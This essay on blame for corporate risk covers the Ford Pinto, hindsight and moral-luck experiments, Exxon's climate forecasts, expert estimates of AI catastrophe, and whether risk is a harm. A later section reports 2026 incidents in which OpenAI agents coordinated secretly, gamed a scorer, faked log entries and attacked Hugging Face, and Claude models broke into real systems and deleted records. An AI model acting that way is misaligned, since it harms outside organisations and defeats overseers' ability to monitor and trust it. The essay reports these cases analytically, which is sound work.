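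The arithmetic was simple:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing the vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Per vehicle, the benefit came to about $4 and the cost to $11.

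Ford did not invent the $200,000 value for a death either. Mother Jones itself traced the number to NHTSA, which had put the cost of a traffic death at $200,725 in 1972, although the magazine said the industry had pressed the agency for a figure. Viscusi writes that Ford took it from typical court awards. The two accounts differ little in substance, since NHTSA's figure, like a court award, consisted mostly of the victim's lost earnings. NHTSA allowed $10,000 for pain and suffering.

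Lost earnings are a poor measure of what a life is worth to the person living it. Economists now estimate that value from the extra pay people get for accepting small risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation was using that value when Viscusi wrote. It is roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s money, and the proposed standard would have been worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death.

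But blaming Ford for not using this method would also be hindsight. Economists had barely begun to make such estimates, and an early one, by Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, was about $200,000.

It is fairer to criticize Ford's count of injuries. Ford assumed one serious burn for every death, but Mother Jones cited a burn specialist who put the ratio at ten to one. At Ford's own value of $67,000 per burn, counting 1,800 burns instead of 180 raises the benefit to $158 million, which exceeds the cost. Some of the extra burns were surely too minor to justify the full amount, but Ford's conclusion still depended heavily on a doubtful number that the company could have checked.

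### What Ford still has to answer for

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed the rest of the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). NHTSA's investigators had found 27 deaths in Pintos that burned after rear-end collisions, far fewer than 500, and some of those people might have died in a better car too. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) sets out Schwartz's comparisons with other cars. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. Across all accidents, the Pinto's death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

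The Pinto does look worse on rear-end fires, the danger that made it infamous. Between 1975 and 1980 its death rate in such fires was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. The comparison is rough, because the other cars' rate was lowered by including the Beetle, whose tank was not in the back, and the Pinto's was lowered by including the improved cars Ford built from 1977. Rear-end fires were rare enough that a car could have a higher death rate from them than its rivals and still be safer overall.

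Ford's own crash tests revealed the Pinto's weakness before anyone bought the car, and a cheap part would have helped, even though the Pinto was not uniquely deadly and the memo does not show Ford trading drivers' lives for profit. The Chevrolet Vega, a direct competitor, passed fuel-leak tests that the Pinto failed. When Ford finally recalled the car in 1978, under pressure from NHTSA, the changes included a plastic shield to keep the bolts away from the tank. By then Ford had spent eight years fighting a federal standard for rear-end collisions. The appeals court in *Grimshaw* relied on the crash tests and the cheap remedies when it found enough evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the danger.

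Two grounds for condemning Ford therefore still hold, that it knew of the danger and that it had a fix available. The harm was real but much smaller than people believed. The case for calling Ford reckless is weaker than it was in 1977, though a reasonable person could still reach that verdict. After three young women died in a Pinto in 1978, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company. But the trial was largely about how Ford had handled the recall, so the acquittal is weak evidence about the original design.

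### Experiments on hindsight

Viscusi doubts that even a perfect analysis would have protected Ford in court. Jurors compare a dead driver's life with $11, and they struggle to imagine the decision as it looked beforehand, when the company faced a small risk spread over millions of cars. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened, and psychologists have measured how strongly it affects judgments of negligence.

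In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million. The students had to apply Judge Learned Hand's rule, which American lawyers often use, that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss (B < P × L). The city therefore needed an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

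Some students played a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 6 of 25 (24%) said yes. Others heard almost the same testimony as jurors, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to judge the city by what it knew at the time, and 15 of 26 (57.7%) found it liable. For a third group, the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the jurors to think of other ways events might have gone. This made practically no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city liable.

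The participants were students who judged alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. More importantly, the experiment shows that the groups disagreed, but not which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that the committee members may have had a "foresight bias" and dismissed the risk of a flood because none had happened yet. A similar bias could lead people to underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe, so we shouldn't assume that people who judge in advance are unbiased.

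Outcome bias, a slightly different mistake, is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even when everyone knows the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions, but their experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, then rated the decision to go ahead from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

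The 44 people who said that the outcome should not count still showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the other participants thought that it should count. It is harder to claim that those participants were making a mistake, since people who openly believe that results matter are at least being consistent when they judge by results.

People judge the same conduct more evenly when they see both a good and a bad outcome. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old standing by a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers still standing where she left him. People who read about only one of the mothers judged Anna more harshly, and in a further study they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average for Anna and 47% for Beth. But when 95 people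 read both stories, 87% blamed the two women equally, and 64% thought the women deserved the same punishment.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, is the most thorough attempt to find a remedy, with ten experiments and 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection money on better kitchens for her workers' lodgings. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read the fatal version thought the flood had been more likely, and mainly for that reason they considered the farmer more negligent and blamed her more.

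Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Giving them both possible endings and then saying which one happened worked better, perhaps because a written alternative is harder to ignore than a judge's advice to imagine one. Testimony from an expert witness that the chance of a flood had been 5% worked best. The two groups then judged the farmer about equally negligent, and the effect on blame fell by roughly half.

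The public usually judges companies under the worst of these conditions. People hear about a single case, together with its outcome, and no expert tells them what the risk was beforehand. Nobody compares Ford's case with that of a carmaker that had a similar fuel tank but better luck.

### Does bad luck make a company more blameworthy?

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for the way blame seems to depend on results outside a person's control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the problem famous in two 1976 papers. Nagel began with the common belief that we can't fairly blame people for what they don't control. Suppose two drivers are equally careless about checking their brakes, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Neither driver controls whether a child runs out, yet we blame the one who killed her far more.

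Nagel thought that blaming both drivers only for their carelessness has larger consequences than we expect, because luck also affects which temptations people face and what character they grow up with. If we subtract everything that people don't control, we may have nothing left to blame them for. He saw a real conflict in our thinking about responsibility, with no easy solution.

Williams imagined a painter, loosely modeled on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. He argued that only success could justify the painter's choice, and that the painter could not know in advance whether he would succeed. Even if he did succeed, he might be unable to justify himself to the family he left. The example fits an AI developer fairly well. If the technology cures diseases and nothing terrible happens, people will probably remember its makers as visionaries, but the people they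 endangered could still ask what right they had to take the risk.

Those who accept moral luck think that a bad result adds to the blame, so they blame the driver who killed the child more than the other driver. The law partly reflects this view, since killing someone by careless driving usually brings a heavier sentence than careless driving alone. The view is most convincing about what a wrongdoer owes afterwards. Ford owed Richard Grimshaw compensation that it did not owe to someone whose Pinto never caught fire. The view is less convincing about how badly Ford behaved when it designed the car, because by then it had done the same thing to both people. Participants in Kneer and Machery's study seem to have made a similar distinction, as they were much more willing to let luck affect punishment than blame.

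On a rival view, results change only our evidence about how careful someone was. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) defend a version of this view in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. They used the story of Peter Garmess, who came home early while his family was away and heard noises upstairs. In their first experiment, with 300 participants, he killed the person he found, who turned out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In the second, with 241, the intruder was either a friend who died or a burglar who escaped unharmed, and in some versions Garmess was unarmed. People blamed Garmess more when the outcome was worse, mostly because they thought he had been more negligent. When he was unarmed, and so hardly negligent, the outcome did not affect blame.

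Kneer and his co-authors attribute results like these to hindsight bias. Nobes and colleagues think people may instead be updating their beliefs rationally. Readers who learn that the victim was a friend realize the noises could have had an innocent cause, and that Garmess should have called out before shooting. Readers of the burglar version may never think of this. This also explains why people are more even-handed when they see both endings, since everyone then has the same information. The experiments so far fit either explanation.

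Nobes and colleagues are right that an outcome can be useful evidence when we know little else. A stranger's car in a ditch is some reason to suspect bad driving. But the outcome becomes less useful as we learn more about what the driver did, and if we have a video of the whole journey, the ditch adds almost nothing. Ford's crash-test reports are a bit like that video, because they show what Ford knew in 1970 much more directly than a fire in 1972 does. An outcome can also reveal a danger that no sensible person could have foreseen, in which case it shows only bad luck.

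### The careless companies nobody remembers

Suppose that 1,000 companies each carelessly run a 1% risk of disaster. About ten of them will have one. Journalists will investigate those ten, lawyers will obtain their files, and business schools will teach their mistakes for decades. The other 990 are just as careless, but nobody will have a reason to read their files. A student who knew only the ten famous cases would think that such carelessness always ends in disaster, although it does so about one time in a hundred. The student might also think the ten were unusually bad companies, although only luck separated them from the other 990.

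Now add 1,000 careful companies that each run a risk of 0.1%. On average one of them will have a disaster as well.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 careless companies | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 careful companies | 1 | 999 |

Ten of the eleven companies with a disaster, or 91%, were careless. This supports Nobes and colleagues, since a disaster is good evidence of carelessness when we have no better evidence. But 990 of the 1,989 companies without a disaster were careless too. That is almost exactly half, the same share we would have assumed before we knew which companies had disasters. When disasters are rare, a clean record is almost no evidence of how careful a company has been. An AI developer therefore gains very little by pointing out that its models have not yet caused a catastrophe.

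Something like this selection probably happened to the Pinto. Danley notes that the Beetle and the Datsun 1200 had much higher overall death rates than the Pinto, and wonders why nobody wrote an article called "VW Madness". Byron Bloch, a safety expert who testified against Ford in the Indiana trial, compared the Pinto's bumper with those of three rivals and said, "I would say they were all bad." Companies also become notorious partly because of the documents they leave behind. Even Mother Jones thought other carmakers put prices on lives, and that Ford was just the only one careless enough to let its calculation reach the public record.

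Companies have a reason not to keep written records of risks when juries can treat those records as evidence of wrongdoing. Viscusi describes how juries in cases against Ford, Chrysler and General Motors treated a written comparison of costs and lives as proof of callousness. One jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle to improve. By the 2000s General Motors staff were avoiding the word "defect", and managers were known for the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. The company failed to report a faulty ignition switch to NHTSA as the law required. It acknowledged 13 deaths, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. Viscusi concedes that nobody has proved that fear of lawsuits created this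 culture, but it is a plausible result of punishing companies for what they write down.

After a disaster, lawyers could use AI developers' risk reports and safety frameworks against them in the same way. We should blame a company that ignored its own analysis or wrote it dishonestly, but having done the analysis at all counts in the company's favor.

### Judging without the outcome

To apply an outcome-free standard, a reviewer establishes what a company knew or should have found out when it made its decision, how likely and serious the harm looked at the time, and what it would have cost to prevent. The reviewer then compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done.

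Ford does better by this standard than it did in 1977, because the death toll no longer counts and the case against it rests on the crash tests, but it still does badly. If by chance nobody had ever hit a Pinto hard enough to start a fire, Ford would have made the same decision with the same test results and would deserve the same criticism. So would any rival that had similar results and did nothing. The tobacco companies gain almost nothing, since they were lying about the evidence long before anyone could count the people harmed by those lies. Removing luck from these verdicts therefore extends blame to more companies and only sometimes reduces it.

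None of this requires a disaster, so people can judge an AI developer today. (Whether the developer also wrongs people by exposing them to a risk that never causes harm is a separate question.) Take the allegation that OpenAI needed days to notice its agents' escape in July 2026. If that is true, we can ask whether a reasonable company would have been monitoring its agents more closely. The answer would be the same whether the agents had shut down a hospital or done nothing before OpenAI noticed.

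Hand's formula is difficult to apply to AI catastrophe because it requires a probability of harm. Kneer and Skoczeń used a fictional river, so they could supply an expert who knew that the chance of a flood was 5%. Nobody can give comparable testimony about AI catastrophe, and estimates range from negligible to Amodei's 10% to 25%. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible and someone who accepts Amodei's figure will put very different probabilities into the formula and may reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

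The disagreement over probability often doesn't matter for cheap precautions. Suppose better monitoring would cost $100 million and prevent a loss of $1 trillion. By Hand's formula, it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.01%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% should both insist on it. They can still disagree about whether a company should stop training more powerful models, which would cost far more. Neglect of an inexpensive safeguard is therefore the easiest charge to establish against a developer now, much as the one-dollar baffle is the most damaging fact about the Pinto.

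People who want to judge developers fairly later should also record their judgments now. METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, and that conclusion is valuable partly because it is dated. If one of those models causes a disaster next year, many people will say that Anthropic must have known, and METR's review will show what informed outsiders believed beforehand. A dated warning would be just as useful to critics, because a company that received one and went ahead could not dismiss their complaints as hindsight.

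## Catastrophic harm that has not happened yet

Cigarettes and the Pinto killed people, whereas AI has not caused the kind of catastrophe critics fear. (Families have sued over the deaths of chatbot users, but those cases concern a different danger.) A defender of AI developers might mean only that no such catastrophe has happened yet, which is true, or that nobody can know whether one ever will. The second claim would be a better defense, because it is hard to blame a company for running a risk that no one can estimate. The history of the oil industry helps to separate the two claims, because the industry's scientists began to forecast the harm from burning oil before most of it had happened.

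### Exxon's climate forecasts

By 1977 Exxon's scientists were warning executives about "potentially catastrophic" global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate the company's forecasts were in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran, usually with outside researchers. The scientists took the other four from third parties and discussed them in internal reports.

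Carbon dioxide traps heat, and raising its concentration in the air from C₀ to C adds about 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts of heating per square meter, or about 3.7 watts for a doubling. A climate model estimates how much the Earth's surface warms in response. A forecast can therefore be wrong because people emit more or less than expected or because the climate responds more or less strongly. Supran and colleagues ran one test on warming over time and another on warming relative to the extra heating, in which a wrong guess about emissions did not count against the model.

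| Projections consistent with what happened | Out of all 16 | Out of 12 separate graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to extra heating | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by university and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect forecast and zero means it did no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, was poor and overestimated warming.

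Supran and Oreskes have given expert input in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work, but the documents are public and others can repeat the comparison. A bigger problem with judging Exxon by the accuracy of its forecasts is that nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast for 2019 would come true. Exxon's managers could know that their own scientists agreed with the independent ones, and this is a fairer basis for blaming them than the later temperature record.

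In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not yet have "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for about two decades, including that warming caused by humans would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. Five of the twelve documents with projections were papers in scientific publications, but few members of the public read them compared with the number who heard Raymond.

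ExxonMobil was wrong to mislead people about warming while most of the harm was still to come, and critics did not have to wait for the worst of it before objecting. So an AI developer cannot defend itself merely by saying that the harm has not happened yet. Its defense has to rest on how much it knows about the harm, and the two cases differ a good deal on that point.

### Experts' estimates of the risk from AI

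No formula connects the size of an AI model to the probability of a catastrophe, so most estimates of that probability are expert opinion. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each received one of three questions about extinction. The broadest asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

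Such numbers depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organizers asked the audience almost the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so their answers are weak evidence about AI. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus were much less worried. According to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

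Experts don't agree on which danger to worry about most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% of participants chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

The disagreement is just as wide among the most eminent people in the field. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. LeCun thinks it is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. He found that one camp sees AI as a tool people can control and another sees it as an agent they may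 be unable to control. Many skilled researchers also knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Familiarity with the subject does not show which camp is right, because learning the arguments may make people worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study AI safety.

None of these opinions can be tested the way Supran and colleagues tested Exxon's forecasts. If the company's 1982 forecast had been badly wrong, temperature measurements would have shown it within a few decades. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% both expect next year to pass without one, and if it does, neither has much reason to concede to the other. In the meantime, they can look at how AI systems behave when their developers' controls fail, and more evidence of this emerged in 2026 than in any earlier year.

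### The Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs in detail the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three researchers are from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task used that store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined it and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

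Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce one without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would inspect their logs and reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed, as far as the investigators could tell. On July 11 about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

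The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by deliberately ending their runs to collect information for the rest. Others learned to make their logs show one command while they ran a different one. Investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the logs they examined, though all the fakes were small and easy to spot.

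In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the deception was aimed at the scorer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

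The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long logs to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how well it had handled its own investigation, or what had happened earlier, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week, but very little evidence of how careful OpenAI had been.

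### Anthropic's four intrusions

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth case in August and published a fuller assessment in September. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

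- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then realized that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the log, it usually continued the attack.
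- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it failed to abort its task. This happened in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that the internet was a simulation, but it had revised this view by September. When researchers edited Mythos 5's log to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the intrusions to biased reasoning and "recklessness", by which it means a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm, rather than the legal fault. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

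Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its revision made the product look worse, which is some reason to trust the revision. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The assessment leaves out a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

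Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise to test other models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was correct in this case, so it is hard to tell from this experiment what they would do to a real company.

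### What the incidents show about catastrophic risk

Hundreds of AI agents have now secretly cooperated to get around their makers' restrictions without anyone asking them to, which people could dismiss as science fiction before 2026. The incidents also revealed weaknesses in the developers' precautions. The agents got out through ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misbehavior this serious. A developer cannot credibly claim next year that it had no reason to expect agents to leave a test environment.

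But in every case the agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards in its released products. There is no sign that any agent was seeking power or trying to injure anyone, and nobody died. Predicting the end of civilization from these events requires assuming that far more capable agents will behave the same way, that their developers will fail to correct them, and that the damage will spread until it can't be repaired. LeCun and Bengio already disagree about those assumptions.

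Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that developers will catastrophically lose control of AI, and that an incident like OpenAI's is twice as likely in a world heading for that outcome as in one that is not. The incident changes the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises their estimate to 9.5%. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and interprets the incident the same way ends up at 0.2%, so the estimates still differ by a factor of almost fifty. The two people could also disagree about whether "twice as likely" is right, since early accidents are common in technologies that people later learn to control.

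### Blame when nobody can measure the probability

Recklessness requires a substantial risk, so someone who shares LeCun's view will say that AI developers are not reckless because there is hardly any risk to disregard. Another objection is that the probability of catastrophe has no definite value. We can say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because people have tossed many coins, but no one has a record of civilizations that built superhuman AI. If 5% and 20% are just expressions of mood, it seems unfair to condemn a company based on either.

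The Health Physics Society, a group of radiation safety experts, took a similar position in 1996. It said that people should not make numerical estimates of risk for doses below 5 rem in a year, because nobody can detect any harm at that level. Hansson (2004) cites this statement in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* and considers it untenable. As a rule of thumb, researchers can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least a tenth of the existing rate. If 10% of people die of that disease anyway, an exposure that kills one more person in a hundred may escape notice. Most people would find that risk alarming, whether or not a study could confirm it.

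He also points out that how much proof we need depends on the stakes. Suppose you check a revolver carefully and conclude that it is empty. You would say you know it is empty, but you would still be right to refuse if someone pointed it at your head and asked to pull the trigger. Similarly, regulators may restrict a chemical on evidence too weak for a textbook. By this standard, people who defend AI developers by saying that nobody has proved AI will cause a catastrophe are demanding more proof than regulators need.

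Hansson's point that experts can be wrong also makes their disagreement a reason for care. Someone who gives 90% confidence to LeCun's estimate of zero and 10% to Bengio's estimate of 20% should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. To get that below one in a million, they would have to be more than 99.9995% sure that LeCun is right, and nobody should be that sure of one side when the field's leading researchers are split.

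Almost any technology has some expert who predicts disaster, and we can't halt every such technology. This argument therefore works only if the worried experts deserve some weight, because they know the subject or offer evidence that others can examine. Bengio's view meets that condition more easily than a stranger's would. The argument also doesn't settle what taking care would involve. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the following five years would be better for humanity.

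AI developers look better than Exxon did when judged on what they know. Exxon's scientists could say roughly how much warming to expect, while the company told the public that such predictions were impossible. AI developers are telling the truth when they say that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. But not knowing the odds doesn't excuse a company that believes the danger may be large, just as a driver who closes his eyes on a busy road is reckless even though he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. A company whose leaders sincerely agree with LeCun has not consciously disregarded a large risk, so critics would have to accuse it of negligence and argue that a reasonable company would have taken the opposing evidence more seriously.

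### Can a risk wrong someone it never hurts?

American courts seldom make a careless company pay damages unless its carelessness has harmed someone. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) document how widely courts and scholars treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. They argue for relaxing that requirement. Criminal law can apply before anyone is harmed, as when police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anyone.

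Moral judgment is closer to criminal law here. Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, although there is a 50% chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would conclude that she made the right decision. Philosophers disagree more about whether she also harmed the people on the bridge, who were uninjured and never learned of the danger.

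The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to one makes them worse off even if the risked outcome never happens. Rowe (2021) rejects this in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, using an example in which Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine holding twenty balls. The gun will fire if number 13 comes up. Another ball comes up, and Adam goes home unaware of the danger. If a perfect predictor had told a guardian of Adam's interests that this would happen, the guardian would have paid nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the risk itself did Adam no harm.

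In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that the perfect predictor spoils the example. He treats an objective probability as the best judgment anyone could make from all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction was possible, the chance of ball 13 was zero and Adam never faced a risk. Otherwise, the guardian would have had good reason to pay. Stefánsson also describes a woman who has a dangerous heart condition all her life but never learns of it or suffers from it. He thinks the condition could still set back her interest in being safe. This is hard to be sure about, because her life went exactly as it would have with a healthy heart.

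The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the Perry of *Negligence Without Harm*) denies that risk is a harm. One of his objections is that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Suppose two neighbors walk under a loose balcony every day and it never falls. One would hate the risk if she knew about it, and the other enjoys a bit of danger. If harm consists in frustrating what people want, the balcony harms only the first neighbor, even though both face the same chance of being crushed. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, doubts that this refutes Finkelstein, since anyone who thinks a good life depends on getting what one wants will accept the result. But the harm then depends on the victim's tastes, which is awkward for judging a company that endangers everyone.

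John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks that risk harms people by narrowing their options. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam has one fewer safe path, even if he never goes that way. This explains why we object to traps that catch nobody, but Oberdiek concedes that not every risk meaningfully narrows someone's choices. A trap deep in a forest that Adam will never visit barely limits him. Oberdiek's account also fits the AI case poorly, because although a catastrophe would close off everyone's options, the mere risk of one leaves most people choosing among the same jobs, homes and plans as before.

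Bowen's example shows why it may matter less than it seems whether risk is itself a harm. A woman enters her sleeping housemate's room, plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the housemate, and never does it again. The gun does not fire and the housemate sleeps on. On the usual view, something harms us only if it leaves us worse off than we would otherwise have been, and the housemate is no worse off. Yet what the woman did plainly matters morally. Bowen concludes that the importance of risk can't lie in its being harmful. This seems the most sensible position, although Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, describes the denial that risk is harm as the dominant view and argues against it.

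In another of Rowe's examples, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, intending to kill him, and reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet. She has loaded a blank by mistake, so Adam is never in danger, but Rowe thinks she wrongs him anyway. An AI developer does not intend to kill anyone, which makes it far less wicked than Beth, but part of Rowe's point still applies. If LeCun is right, today's developers may be running no real risk of extinction. A developer that believed the risk was 10% and went ahead without a good reason would still have acted wrongly, because on the evidence it had, it was willing to gamble with other people's lives.

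Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Nobody could live by an absolute version. Someone who drives carefully past your house slightly raises your chance of dying, and if you could forbid that, your neighbors could forbid you to heat your home with coal. Hansson doubts that ignoring every probability below some cutoff would solve this, because a theory of rights gives no principled way to choose the cutoff. His starting point still puts the burden of justification on whoever creates the risk. The public can therefore ask an AI developer to justify exposing them to a possible catastrophe without first showing that one is coming.

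It still makes some difference that no catastrophe has happened. Rowe thinks imposing a risk is less wrong than it would be if the risk were itself a harm. Developers also owe no one compensation for an extinction that has not happened, whereas Anthropic may well owe something to the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted.

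## How much risk very large benefits could justify

People condemned cigarette makers and Ford partly because the public got so little in exchange for the danger. Cigarettes gave smokers some pleasure, and leaving a safer part out of a car saved a few dollars ($11 in the best-known figure). AI developers say their products will cure diseases and make the world far richer. If they are right, the benefits are large, and critics have to say how much risk they could justify.

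### What developers promise and what AI has delivered

The most detailed promises come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Anthropic's chief executive imagined millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields (Amodei, 2024). He predicted that they could produce 50 to 100 years of medical progress within five to ten years of their arrival. He also expected them to improve mental health and government and reduce poverty, but warned that all of these predictions could easily be wrong.

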